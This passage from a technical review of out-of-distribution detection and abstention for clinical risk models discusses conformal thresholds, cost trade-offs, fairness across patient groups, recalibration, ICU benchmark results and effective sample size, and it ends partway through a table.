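The calibration set contains only familiar patients, so it provides no information about how many unfamiliar ones fall below τ. A program that abstained at random on one patient in twenty would satisfy the same 5% limit, and it would detect 5% of unfamiliar patients.

*PathoSafe* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much detection can vary at one threshold. It describes a check small enough for a cheap portable microscope used to detect malaria in blood cells. The check uses a form of Mahalanobis distance on image features instead of the maximum kernel activation, but its threshold is set by the same conformal method, with α = 0.05. It abstained on 5.7% of familiar cells, 92.6% of cells from another site with a different malaria species, 99.7% of white blood cells and 84.3% of parasite eggs. He and colleagues could not predict the last three rates from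 the calibration cells, and they claim no guarantee for them.

### When unfamiliar patients are rare

Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are unfamiliar. The table compares two thresholds for the same detector.

| False rejection rate | Detection rate | Unfamiliar patients rejected | Familiar patients rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
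| 1% | 50% | 50 | 99 | 34% |

At the 5% setting, six out of seven abstentions are for patients the model could have scored. Staff who see this may start to ignore the alerts. The 1% setting produces about a quarter as many abstentions, but the model scores 50 unfamiliar patients instead of 20.

A designer can also directly limit the share of rejections that are mistaken. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to conformal p-values, keeps this share at or below a chosen limit q on average. For a batch of m patients, the program sorts the p-values, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest is at most qj/m, and rejects the j patients with the smallest p-values. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) derives upper limits on the same share that hold simultaneously for every number of rejections, so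 an analyst can look at the data before choosing how many patients to reject.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs a large calibration set when unfamiliar patients are rare. With 999 calibration patients, no p-value can be below 0.001. For 10,000 patients and a limit of 20%, j must be at least 50 before qj/m reaches 0.001, so the program rejects either nobody or at least 50 patients. The procedure also needs the whole batch before the program can decide about any patient, so it may suit a weekly review of records but not an emergency department.

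*Act or Defer* (Jin, Moon and Zitnik, 2026) presents StratCP, which applies the same kind of limit to patients selected for immediate clinical action. For example, it can select patients so that on average no more than 5% of their predictions are wrong, and defer the rest. In a test with 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected an average of 119 patients and standard conformal prediction selected 98, both within the 5% limit. When predicting a gene mutation in brain tumours, 4.6% of StratCP's selected predictions were wrong, compared with 9.6% for the standard method. StratCP defers patients when the model's confidence is low, so it could still select an unfamiliar patient for whom the model is confident but wrong.

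Patients who pass a threshold on the maximum kernel activation, s(x), are not a random sample of all patients. A hospital that wants to know how accurate the released risk scores are should therefore check them on past patients who also pass the threshold. Jin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to deferred patients in StratCP, calibrating the predictions for them using only past cases that the same rule would have deferred.

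### Weighing wrong scores against withheld ones

The choice between the two settings depends on how much harm a misleading score does compared with a withheld one. If withholding a score does 1 unit of harm to any patient, in staff time and delay, and scoring an unfamiliar patient does c units, then the total harm at the 1% setting is 50c + 149, because the hospital scores 50 unfamiliar patients and withholds 149 scores. The total is 20c + 575 at the 5% setting and 100c without abstention.

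| Setting | c = 2 | c = 10 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | **200** | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1% false rejection, 50% detection | 249 | **649** | 1,149 |
| 5% false rejection, 80% detection | 615 | 775 | **975** |

The best choice changes at c = 3.0 and again at c = 14.2. Below 3.0, the check does more harm than good. Above 14.2, catching 30 more unfamiliar patients justifies withholding 426 more scores.

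These limits depend heavily on how common unfamiliar patients are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 patients were unfamiliar, the 5% setting would be better whenever c exceeded 2.2. A hospital that has just started admitting a new kind of patient may therefore need a stricter check than one with a stable population, even if the harm per patient is the same.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best possible rule for a classifier with known costs. It abstains when

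r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > ε₁

Here ε₁ is the penalty for rejecting a familiar case, ε₂ the penalty for scoring an unfamiliar one, ε₃ the penalty for rejecting an unfamiliar one, and π the share of cases that are unfamiliar. r(x) is the expected penalty for a wrong prediction on a familiar case with input values x, so it measures ambiguity. g(x) is how common those values are among unfamiliar cases divided by how common they are among familiar ones.

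For a risk model that reports a probability, ambiguity is not a reason to abstain, so the designer can leave out r(x). With c = 20 and 1% of patients unfamiliar, the model should then abstain when a patient's values are more than 5.2 times as common among unfamiliar patients as among familiar ones. The maximum kernel activation only roughly indicates how common those values are among familiar patients, and nobody knows how common they are among patients with a disease that has yet to appear.

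For a classifier that must give a yes-or-no answer, both terms matter. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) combines them in a rule that lets the user set their relative weight. On artificial data, Franc and colleagues required every method to accept at least 70% of familiar cases and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. The combined rule made errors on 13.3% of the familiar cases it accepted, compared with 14.3% for the best method that used a single score.

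Their rule assigns the full penalty ε₂ to every unfamiliar case that gets a prediction. This is too pessimistic for risk scores, which can work well on unfamiliar patients, as GRACE did in Thailand and China. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, make a related objection to out-of-distribution detectors, which also discard familiar cases that the model would have classified correctly. They would instead judge a rejection rule by the error rate among accepted cases and the share of cases it accepts. In the hospital example, if only half of the unfamiliar patients would get a misleading score, the average harm per unfamiliar patient falls from 20 units to 10, which makes the 1% setting the better one.

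It is hard to agree on how much harm each kind of error does, so Franc and colleagues also describe rules that need only limits on rates. A hospital could require the model to score at least 95% of familiar patients and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones, or it could limit the share of scored patients who are unfamiliar. In the example, that share is 1% without abstention, 0.5% at the 1% setting and 0.2% at the 5% setting. To apply a limit on this share, the hospital must estimate how many of its patients are unfamiliar.

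### Patient groups with higher rejection rates

A low overall false rejection rate can hide the complete exclusion of a small group. Suppose 400 of 10,000 familiar patients belong to one ethnic group or have one rare condition. If the model abstains on all 400 and on 1% of the other 9,600, it rejects 496 patients. The overall rate is 4.96%, within the 5% limit, even though nobody in the group gets a score.

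The maximum kernel activation tends to produce this pattern because a small group has fewer reference patients, so its members are usually further from their nearest match. Research on classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low has found a similar problem. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that abstention can widen differences in accuracy between groups, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes this to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. Abstention can even lower accuracy on the cases the model still accepts for the groups that already have the worst results.

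One remedy is for the designer to set a separate threshold for each group, using only that group's calibration patients. The proof then applies within each group, so each has an average false rejection rate of at most 5%. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) cites a study of skin images in which calibration by group maintained conformal coverage across demographic groups. It also notes that researchers have rarely used conformal methods in risk models built on tabular clinical data.

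Setting a separate threshold for each group requires a larger calibration set. A set of 999 contains about 40 patients from a 4% group, which gives k = 2. The group's actual false rejection rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 13%. To get 999 calibration patients from the group, the hospital would need about 25,000 familiar patients in total.

Results in *PORTRAIT* (Oehring, 2026) suggest that separate calibration can do more harm than good. The paper describes a tool of the same name that shows where a patient lies relative to a reference population on 12 measures of heart and metabolic health. The tool has a conformal threshold and abstains when the calibration data cannot support a result, but it doesn't predict outcomes or use the maximum kernel activation. Oehring tested it on 2,247 people in six groups, aiming for 90% coverage, so the calibrated range should contain nine in ten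 people.

With one threshold set from a fixed reference population of 9,421, coverage was between 86.4% and 90.3% in all six groups, and the tool abstained on 11.3% of people. When each group had its own threshold, set from far fewer records, coverage fell as low as 71% and abstention doubled to 22.7%. Oehring attributes the difference to the amount of calibration data. This can fully explain the difference only if some groups were very small, because an error of 19 percentage points would rarely occur by chance even with 100 calibration records. The result supports a shared threshold when groups have similar values, but a shared threshold does not help a group whose members are all far from the reference patients.

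Another option is to state that the data cannot support a claim about a group. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, do this for medical image classifiers that recommend an action. Their program tests separately whether the rate of harmful actions is low enough overall and in each group, and withholds any claim that fails. In one test, the classifier made no harmful recommendations in 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. The program still did not certify an error rate below 5%, because after correction for the number of claims tested, the true rate could have been as high as 21.6%.

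Even without that correction, 42 cases would not be enough. If the true error rate were 6.9%, there would still be a 5% chance of no errors in 42 cases. The same arithmetic applies to false rejections. To show with 95% confidence that the model rejects fewer than 5% of a group, a hospital must test at least 59 members of that group and find that the model rejects none of them.

Equal rejection rates across groups do not make the risk scores equally reliable. A lower threshold for a small group lets the model score members who have no close match in the training data, but it also accepts more patients who really are unfamiliar. Collecting more training records from the group would address the lack of close matches directly. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) warns developers against using abstention as an excuse for not collecting representative data.

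### Repeated records and small numbers of hospitals

Hospital databases often hold several records for one patient, which can break the calibration. If a patient's Monday record is in the reference set and their Tuesday record is in the calibration set, the two nearly match, and the Tuesday record gets an s close to 1.

Suppose every patient has four daily records, and a program assigns each record to the reference set or the calibration set at random with equal probability. Each calibration record then has a 7 in 8 chance that at least one of the same patient's other records is in the reference set. If all the calibration records with such a match score high, the lowest 5% of calibration values come entirely from the 12.5% without one. Only those records resemble new patients, who have no records in the reference set, and the threshold excludes 40% of them (5/12.5). The model would therefore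 abstain on about 40% of new patients of a familiar kind instead of 5%. Assigning all of a patient's records to the same set prevents this.

Repeated records from the same patient make the calibration set look larger than it is. With m records per patient and a correlation of ρ between records of the same patient, n records carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) points out that a new subject is not exchangeable with data that contain several observations from one subject.

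The malaria data in *PathoSafe* illustrate the difference. The calibration set had 3,605 cells, but they came from only 30 microscope slides, and cells on one slide share the same staining and lighting. If the correlation between cells on a slide were 0.1, the set would be worth about 280 independent cells. *PathoSafe* divided the slides between calibration and testing in 200 different ways. The share of familiar cells rejected averaged 5.0% and ranged from 3.5% to 6.8% in 95% of the divisions, whereas the same number of independent cells would give a range of roughly 4% to 6%. The share exceeded 5% in 98 divisions, which is close to the half expected for a rate centred on 5%. When each slide counted equally, the average rejection rate was 4.0%, and only 9 divisions exceeded 5%.

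The effect was much worse for another guarantee in the same study, an upper limit on how often the classifier mislabels blurred or noisy images. Treating the cells as independent gave a limit of 5.4%, which held in only 40 of the 200 divisions. Treating the slides as independent gave 25.2%, which held in all of them. This change also reversed the decision on whether a program for cleaning up the images reduced the error rate below 23.9%, the rate without it. The cell-based limit appeared to prove easily that it did, but the slide-based limit did not. The researchers estimate that 38 independent slides would have been enough, so adding a few more patients would have helped more than adding thousands of cells.

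The simplest way to set the threshold on s(x) is to use one randomly chosen record per patient in the calibration set. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, give a method that keeps all the records. Each of the K calibration patients has a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among that patient's records, and the new patient has the remaining 1/(K + 1). The model abstains on a new record x if the new patient's weight plus the weight of all calibration records with scores at or below s(x) is at most α.

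If the designer wants the 5% limit to hold at a hospital that supplied no data, the same method works with each hospital taking the place of a patient in the formula. With K calibration hospitals, the new hospital's share alone is 1/(K + 1), which exceeds 5% if K is less than 19. With ten hospitals, the model would never abstain, however many patients they supplied. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to use the first few records from the new hospital, and tests it on simulated data and American census incomes.

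Both versions assume that the new hospital is like a random draw from the same population of hospitals. They also change the meaning of "familiar", because the limit on false rejections now applies to patients at hospitals the model has never seen as well. Either is sensible for a score that many similar hospitals will use, but a designer who wants the check to react to any new hospital should calibrate only on patients from the original ones.

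### Recalibrating after the population changes

The 5% limit holds only while new patients of the familiar kind remain exchangeable with the calibration patients. An ageing population or a new laboratory machine can gradually end this exchangeability. *Calibration-First Cross-Cohort Multimodal Temporal Learning for Transferable Asthma-Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives the same caveat for its conformal predictions, whose coverage was close to the target in a controlled test but is not guaranteed under unrestricted clinical drift.

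A change in the rejection rate is a useful warning. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month and a true rejection rate of 5% should see about 50 abstentions a month, and rarely fewer than 36 or more than 64. A month with 90 indicates that something has changed, but the count alone can't show whether the cause is a new disease or a laboratory's change of units.

Recalibration means recomputing τ from recent patients. It brings the overall rejection rate back to about 5% whatever caused the rise, which is dangerous if the cause was a real change in the patient population. Suppose 1,000 of the last 10,000 patients have a new disease, and all of them have lower values of s(x) than anyone else. The old threshold rejected them all. A threshold recomputed from these 10,000 patients rejects only the 500 with the lowest values, so the model starts to score half of the patients with the new disease,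 even though it was not trained on any patients who had it.

When rejections rise, a hospital should find out why before it changes τ. If the cause is a change of units, the hospital should correct the data. If the patients are different, it should compare the model's predicted risks with their actual outcomes. If the predictions are accurate, the hospital can add some of these patients to the reference set and use others for calibration. Otherwise the risk model needs refitting, because a new threshold would let it score these patients without making its predictions more accurate.

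Such checks need enough recent patients with known outcomes. Li and Yu recalibrated a classifier of diabetic eye disease after moving it from one collection of retinal images to another with few severe cases. Their program could not certify that harmful recommendations affected at most 1% of the severe cases, so it reported the observed results without a guarantee. It did the same for chest X-rays and skin images at the 1% limit. In PORTRAIT, coverage held when Oehring reweighted the data to match the American adult population, but failed when the method was transferred to eye measurements from a small number of patients.

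## Tests on hospital records and rival measures

No published study appears to have tested the maximum kernel activation, s(x), on a clinical risk model, so there are no clinical figures for its detection or false rejection rates. The closest evidence comes from tests of other detectors on intensive care records. How well those results apply to s(x) depends on what each detector compares.

The distance to the nearest reference patient would give the same AUROC as s(x) on the same variables, but the main hospital studies did not test that distance on patients' original variables. They tested four related detectors:

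- The k-th nearest neighbour distance compares features from a neural network that predicts death. With k = 1, it ranks patients as s(x) would on those features, which may have suffered feature collapse.
- The local outlier factor (LOF) compares original variables. It divides a patient's distance from their neighbours by the neighbours' typical distance from their own neighbours.
- The Mahalanobis detector also uses features, and measures the Mahalanobis distance from the average for each outcome.
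- Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), a later method by some of the researchers behind DUQ, applies a Gaussian process to learned features. It uses a kernel, but it measures the posterior standard deviation instead of the largest kernel value.

LOF is the best available guide to s(x) on the original variables, but the two can disagree. Suppose two patients are each 1 standard deviation from a different group, and members are 0.1 apart in the first group and 1 apart in the second. The LOF is about 10 for the first patient and about 1 for the second, but a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives both s = 0.61. LOF is more like a version of s(x) that sets the kernel width for each reference patient from the distance to that patient's neighbours.

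### Model uncertainty on intensive care records

In 2020, Ulmer and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They used 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital from the MIMIC-III database and 38,072 stays at many American hospitals from the eICU database. About 13% of the stays in each database ended in death. The researchers turned fourteen measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH, into 588 columns of statistics and filled in missing values with the average.

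The researchers then left one group of patients at a time out of the training data and tested whether the models were less certain about that group than about other patients. The groups included newborns, emergency admissions, elective admissions, and people with kidney failure, epilepsy or thyroid disorders. For comparison, they tested two detectors that do not use the outcome. One was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds a record; a large rebuilding error suggests an unfamiliar patient. The other was probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), which describes the training records with a few linear patterns.

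Only the newborns stood out, and they differed from the training population on more variables than any other group. No method reliably separated the other unfamiliar groups from familiar patients. The autoencoder and PPCA performed poorly, though less so than the models' own uncertainty.

How well the detectors recognised a group as unfamiliar was a poor guide to how well the risk models predicted death in that group. The detectors barely recognised emergency admissions as unfamiliar, yet the risk models predicted death less well for these patients, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74 compared with about 0.85 overall. When the researchers treated all patients in one database as unfamiliar to models trained on the other, the autoencoder and PPCA detected the change best, and the two databases hardly overlapped in a plot. But the risk models still predicted death well in the database they weren't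 trained on, so abstaining on all of its patients would have withheld many useful scores.

Two types of model were better than the others at detecting when the researchers had multiplied a variable by a large factor. One was a set of networks that training pulls towards different random starting points, which makes them more likely to disagree far from the data. The other was a network with a probability distribution for each weight, but it predicted death poorly, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63. Both also detected a change of database in only one direction, so their success may have depended on the particular training data.

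*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for model uncertainty. The researchers trained a network on quarterly batches of Mexican COVID-19 records and measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats each prediction many times with different random parts of the network switched off and records how much the answers vary. The method flagged new patients whose uncertainty exceeded the 95th percentile for the training period. These patients accounted for most of the prediction errors. Among the rest, performance was better and hardly changed as the pandemic went on.

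Ulmer and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo dropout and found that it did not reliably identify unfamiliar patients. This is compatible with the Mexican study, which measured whether the model made more errors on flagged patients. A classifier makes many of its errors on familiar patients whose risk is near 50%. Predicted probabilities also tend to vary most for those patients, because a given change in the logit changes the probability most near 50%. The Mexican result therefore supports using uncertainty to find likely errors, but does not show that the flagged patients were unfamiliar.

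### Patients who were not ready for discharge

Zadorozhny and colleagues based their 2021 tests on a score that doctors would use to help decide whether a patient can leave intensive care. The score predicts death or readmission within seven days of discharge, which happened to 4.9% of patients. In the main test, they treated patients on their last day in intensive care at Amsterdam University Medical Centers as familiar and those further from discharge as unfamiliar.

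This design gives the labels "near" and "far" a clinical meaning, because patients with more days of treatment ahead generally differ more from those about to leave. The AUROC rose with the number of days to discharge for every detector except DUE. The best detector was a normalising flow, a network that learns to transform the training data into a normal distribution and can then estimate how common a new patient's values are. It was nearly perfect for patients four or five days from discharge.

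In other tests, the flow reached an AUROC of up to 0.98 for patients receiving drugs that support the heart or blood pressure. It exceeded 0.90 for 130 patients with COVID-19 and for 140 with suspected COVID-19, while the autoencoder and PPCA exceeded 0.70 for the confirmed cases. If the training records ended in 2016, as the public version of the database does, these COVID-19 results may partly reflect later changes in care rather than the disease.

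DUE's poor result is relevant because the Matérn 1/2 kernel it used in this study is the same function as the Laplace kernel. But DUE represented the whole training population by 50 points, in features from a four-layer network. Either the small number of points or information lost in the features could explain the failure. The test therefore gives little reason to expect poor results from a kernel that compares a patient's original variables with those of thousands of stored patients.

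The flow's advantage also depended on the type of variable. In a second version of the dataset, 84 of the 150 variables were categorical, and the flow did poorly on one of the groups of patients who had died. That group contained only four people, so the result means little. But the researchers expect such models to have trouble with categorical variables, because the models are designed for continuous values.

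Zadorozhny and colleagues did not test altered values, and refer readers to Ulmer and colleagues for that. They measured computing time at 0.6 milliseconds per patient for the autoencoder, 4 for LOF and 78 for the flow. Explaining a result took much longer. A standard method that estimates each variable's contribution needed about 2 seconds per patient for the autoencoder and 68 for LOF. If s(x) is computed on the original variables, a program could explain a result simply by displaying the closest reference patient and listing the differences.

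### The eICU and MIMIC-IV benchmark

In 2023, Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 54,826 patients from eICU and 18,180 from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. Seventeen of the detectors were post-hoc, meaning they use the outputs or internal features of a finished risk model. The researchers tested these 17 on three types of neural network that predicted death in hospital.

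The table gives the AUROC for selected detectors. The last three rows use a residual network (ResNet), in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. "Other care unit" means the familiar patients were from the cardiac and vascular unit. "Under 70" means the familiar patients were older than 70.

| Detector | Other database, eICU familiar | Other database, MIMIC-IV familiar | Other care unit, MIMIC-IV | Under 70, eICU |
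|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.965 | 0.992 | 0.735 | 0.495 |
| Autoencoder | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.794 | 0.500 |
| Normalising flow | 1.000 | 0.874 | 0.318 | 0.497 |
| DUE | 0.734 | 0.982 | 0.598 | 0.495 |
| k-th nearest neighbour, ResNet | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.740 | 0.516 |
| Highest predicted probability, ResNet | 0.636 | 0.195 | 0.650 | 0.471 |

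The far-OOD results look excellent for several methods, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe the problem as almost solved. Post-hoc detectors clearly did better on these tests when they used distance. With MIMIC-IV as the familiar set, the highest predicted probability ranked the two databases in the wrong order, while the Mahalanobis distance on features from the same network separated them almost perfectly.

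A change of database is an easy test, though, because the researchers prepared the two sets of records with different software. A detector could tell them apart partly by differences in processing. Detecting such differences may be useful when a hospital installs a risk model with incompatible data, but it provides little evidence that the detector can identify unusual patients within a single hospital.

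A detector with a high AUROC can also reject many familiar patients. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Under their definitions, this is the share of familiar patients that a detector must reject to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. For LOF on the far-OOD tests, the rate was 3.5% with MIMIC-IV as the familiar set and 17% with eICU. For patients from another care unit, it was 78%. Rejecting patients at random would give a rate of 95%.

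Most near-OOD results were close to chance. When women were the familiar patients, no detector did much better than chance at detecting men in either database, and ethnicity in eICU was almost as difficult. The researchers suggest that the groups may overlap, in which case no detector could reach an AUROC near 1. The number of variables may add to the difficulty. In the eICU age test, age was one of almost 600 columns, if the detectors used it at all.

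*General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* proposes using the trained model to identify which variables support its predictions. The method handles continuous outcomes and survival times, which lack the class probabilities that many post-hoc detectors require. It could stop hundreds of minor variables from hiding an important difference. But, like other checks that rely on what the model uses, it could miss an abnormal sodium level if the model doesn't use sodium.

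The nearest-neighbour results varied greatly with the network used. With MIMIC-IV as the familiar set, the AUROC for the other database was 0.65 using features from a simple network, 0.93 using the ResNet and 0.92 using a transformer. LOF, which needs no network, reached 0.99. These results, like those for the image models, support basing s(x) on the original variables or on features learned without the outcome.

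### Altered values in the benchmark

For the artificial cases with one multiplied value, Azizmalayeri and colleagues averaged the results over 100 choices of variable. These tests come closest to the typing errors that s(x) should catch. The AUROCs for eICU were:

| Detector | Multiplied by 10 | Multiplied by 100 | Multiplied by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.905 |
| DUE | 0.639 | 0.805 | 0.887 |
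| k-th nearest neighbour, ResNet | 0.695 | 0.848 | 0.879 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet | 0.744 | 0.889 | 0.913 |
| Highest predicted probability, ResNet | 0.494 | 0.351 | 0.168 |

The distance-based detectors improved as the error grew, while the highest predicted probability became worse at detecting it. LOF had the largest advantage at the smallest factor, where the methods using learned features missed many errors.

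One possible reason LOF gained so little between factors of 100 and 1,000 is that multiplication leaves a value of zero unchanged. The columns include the standard deviation of each series, which is zero if every reading is the same. If 19% of the altered records kept their original values and a detector caught all the others, it would rank the unchanged records correctly half the time. Its AUROC would then be 0.81 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.905, the same as LOF's. The researchers assume that the multiplied values are clearly different from familiar ones, but zeros and values near zero may be exceptions. Their figures could therefore underestimate how well distance detects a creatinine of 97 mg/dl.

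These are still averages over hundreds of columns, most of which describe the same few measurements in different ways. In a risk score with eight variables, one bad value would stand out more. In a real intensive care record, a typing error could also affect several columns at once, because one false reading changes the average, maximum and standard deviation. The benchmark altered only one column at a time.

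### Prediction quality among unfamiliar patients

Azizmalayeri (2026) updated this work in a University of Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, and again found that detectors recognise obvious cases but perform poorly on subtle ones. Azizmalayeri also examined the predictions of two models, one for fall risk and one for benchmarking, which compares intensive care units after allowing for how ill their patients are. Both models predicted less well for out-of-distribution patients. This finding is more relevant to abstention than detection alone, because withholding a score helps only if the score would have been misleading.

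The thesis proposes a correction called Capturing Extreme Activations, whose name could be confused with s(x). The correction treats unusually large values inside a neural network as a sign of overconfidence, whereas a large kernel activation means the patient is familiar. The thesis also identifies unfamiliar patients when testing a risk model at a new hospital. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) has the same aim. It uses a generative model, which learns to produce realistic artificial patients, to measure how similar each patient is to a target population.

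Another study of intensive care, *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, compared models from individual hospitals with one trained on their pooled data. The Amsterdam model's performance fell as patients' out-of-distribution scores rose. The pooled model and the other hospitals' models performed worse overall, but their performance stayed fairly stable. The 1% of patients with the highest scores were the only group for which every model got worse.

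This supports a strict definition of "unfamiliar", at least for that detector. A threshold that rejected the top 5% or 10% would have withheld scores from many patients for whom most models worked about as well as usual. The trend in the Amsterdam model may also have come from one group of patients, labelled CTC, rather than from unfamiliarity in general, because all the models performed similarly once the researchers excluded that group.

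### The unreliability score

Myers and colleagues developed a measure that asks whether the training data support the risk a model gives, instead of whether they contain a similar patient. Their unreliability score, U, is the difference between the model's risk, ŷ, and a second estimate from the same data:

U = | βp / (βp + 1 − p) − ŷ |

Here p is the share of training patients who died, and β is how common a score of ŷ is among patients who die, divided by how common it is among survivors. To estimate β for GRACE, the researchers fitted one multivariate normal distribution to the patients who died and another to the survivors. They then drew at least a million artificial patients from each distribution and calculated the GRACE risk of each artificial patient.

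Suppose p is 7.5% and GRACE gives a risk of 40%. If that risk is 15 times as common among artificial patients who die as among those who survive, the second estimate is 1.125 / (1.125 + 0.925) = 55%, and U is 0.15. In the GRACE data, only 1% of patients had a U above 0.11.

The researchers fitted the distributions to 13,777 patients and tested on another 29,286, of whom 7.0% died within six months. Among the 1% of test patients with the highest U, GRACE underestimated the risk of death, made larger errors relative to the group's death rate, and was worse at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived. Each of the 100 random test samples contained a fifth of the test patients, so this group had only about 59 people in each sample.

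Another test used a model that predicts stroke in hospital. The model ranked patients less well in the 1% with the highest U, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant. There were only 85 strokes among 16,618 patients, so any result for 1% of the patients is uncertain.

Both terms of U depend on the patient only through ŷ, so two patients with the same predicted risk always have the same U. In the earlier logistic example, the average patient and the 90-year-old with a creatinine of 0.2 both had a predicted risk of 12%. Their U is therefore the same, although s(x) is 1 for the average patient and about 0.000005 for the 90-year-old. Myers and colleagues also give a version of U that compares ŷ with a risk estimated from the patient's own variables, which could distinguish the two. They used the simpler version because it is easier to calculate.

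Because U depends on ŷ, the drop in the c statistic is also hard to interpret. If the patients with the highest U all have similar predicted risks, those predictions give little basis for ranking them, and the c statistic would fall even if every predicted risk were accurate. The underestimated risk of death is stronger evidence that U detects a real problem.

U can detect errors that s(x) misses. If GRACE gave a risk of 40% to a large group of patients whose true risk was 55%, each would have many close matches and an s near 1, but a high U could still reveal the error. U is also easier to share than a set of reference patients, because it needs only the averages and covariances of the two outcome groups and the overall death rate. A low U does not show that GRACE's estimate is right, because the two estimates can agree and both be wrong, and the normal distributions may fit unfamiliar patients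 poorly.

Myers and colleagues compared U with the trust score, an existing measure that uses nearest-neighbour distances. For a patient predicted to survive, the trust score is the distance to the nearest patient who died divided by the distance to the nearest survivor. GRACE underestimated risk for the 1% of patients with the lowest trust scores, but its error and c statistic were about the same for them as for everyone else. The stroke model made smaller errors for patients with low trust scores than for other patients.

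These results reveal little about s(x), because the trust score divides one distance by another, which removes the information about familiarity. A patient who is 0.2 from the nearest survivor and 0.4 from the nearest death has a trust score of 2, and so does a patient who is 10 from the nearest survivor and 20 from the nearest death. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, s is 0.98 for the first patient and almost zero for the second. The trust score mainly measures which outcome group is closer, so it reflects ambiguity more than familiarity.

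### Effective sample size

Effective sample size expresses how much information the training data provide about a patient as a number of similar patients. Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, define it by asking how many identical patients one would have to observe to estimate the risk as precisely as the model does. The outcome variance for a patient with risk p̂ is p̂(1 − p̂), and averaging n* such patients divides this by n*. Setting the result equal to the variance of the model's prediction gives

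n* = p̂(1 − p̂) / variance of the predicted risk

For example, suppose the predicted risk is 10% and would typically vary by 3 percentage points if someone refitted the model to new data from the same population. Then n* is 0.09 / 0.0009 = 100. A clinician could tell the patient that the figure effectively comes from 100 people like them. Like s(x), n* does not penalise a risk near 50% just because the outcome is uncertain.

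Thomassen and colleagues illustrate the idea with 1,214 heart attack patients from the GUSTO-I trial, only 28 of whom arrived in shock. Patients in shock had effective sample sizes of 25 to 28 in a linear model with age and shock, and 22 to 56 in the corresponding logistic model. Effective sample size provides information that s(x) cannot, because a new patient in shock might have a near-identical match among the 28 and an s close to 1, even though the data allow only a rough estimate of the effect of shock.

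The example also shows a trade-off in choosing variables. Adding shock to a model that used only age slightly increased the effective sample size for most patients but greatly reduced it for those in shock. Predictions for these patients became less certain but probably closer to the truth, because the age-only model treated them like everyone else of the same age. A rule that rejected low effective sample sizes would therefore favour a model that ignored shock.

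"Similar" patients here need not be close to the patient being scored, because a regression model assumes that a variable has the same effect everywhere and can therefore use data from patients far away. In ordinary linear regression with independent standardised variables and n training patients, the formula simplifies to n* = n / (1 + d²), where d is the patient's distance from the average training patient. The value of n* therefore does not depend on whether any training patients are nearby.

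The next table shows the measure for the earlier two-variable example, with 10,000 training patients and independent, normally distributed variables. The second column gives the expected number of training patients within 1 standard deviation of the patient being scored, where the Gaussian kernel value is at least 0.61.

| Patient | Training patients nearby | Effective sample size, linear model | Effective sample size, logistic model |
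|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, creatinine 1.0 mg/dl | 3,900 | 10,000 | 7,900 |
| Aged 100, creatinine 3.3 mg/dl | 0.13 | 385 | 960 |
| Aged 90, creatinine 0.2 mg/dl | 0.13 | 385 | 420 |
| Aged 67, creatinine 1.1 mg/dl mistyped as 97 | 0 | 76 | 1,900 |

The logistic model's effective sample size for the centenarian is 960, although there is only about a one in eight chance that the training data contain even one patient within 1 standard deviation. The record with the typing error has an effective sample size of 1,900, more than either of the genuine but unusual patients, though a check on s(x) would easily reject it. The effective sample size eventually rises without limit as the predicted risk approaches 0% or 100%, because the factor p̂(1 − p̂) shrinks so fast.

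Thomassen and colleagues recognise that large effective sample sizes under extreme extrapolation are counterintuitive. They argue that if the model is correct and risk keeps rising with a variable, one can be increasingly sure that a very extreme patient's risk is close to 100%. But effective sample size measures uncertainty about the model's coefficients and assumes that its form is right, which a familiarity check should question for patients far from the data.

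For more complicated models, the variance has no simple formula. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) estimate it by simulation in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*. They use the fitted model to generate new outcomes for the training patients, refit the model to those outcomes, and repeat this 200 times. A hospital would receive the 200 refitted models along with the original, score a new patient with all of them, and calculate the variance of the predictions. It would not need any other patient's records.

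The researchers applied this to 23,034 American patients from GUSTO-I and trained five types of model to predict death within 30 days. On patients from other countries, all five had c statistics of 0.82 or 0.83. Their effective sample sizes for the American patients were very different:

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
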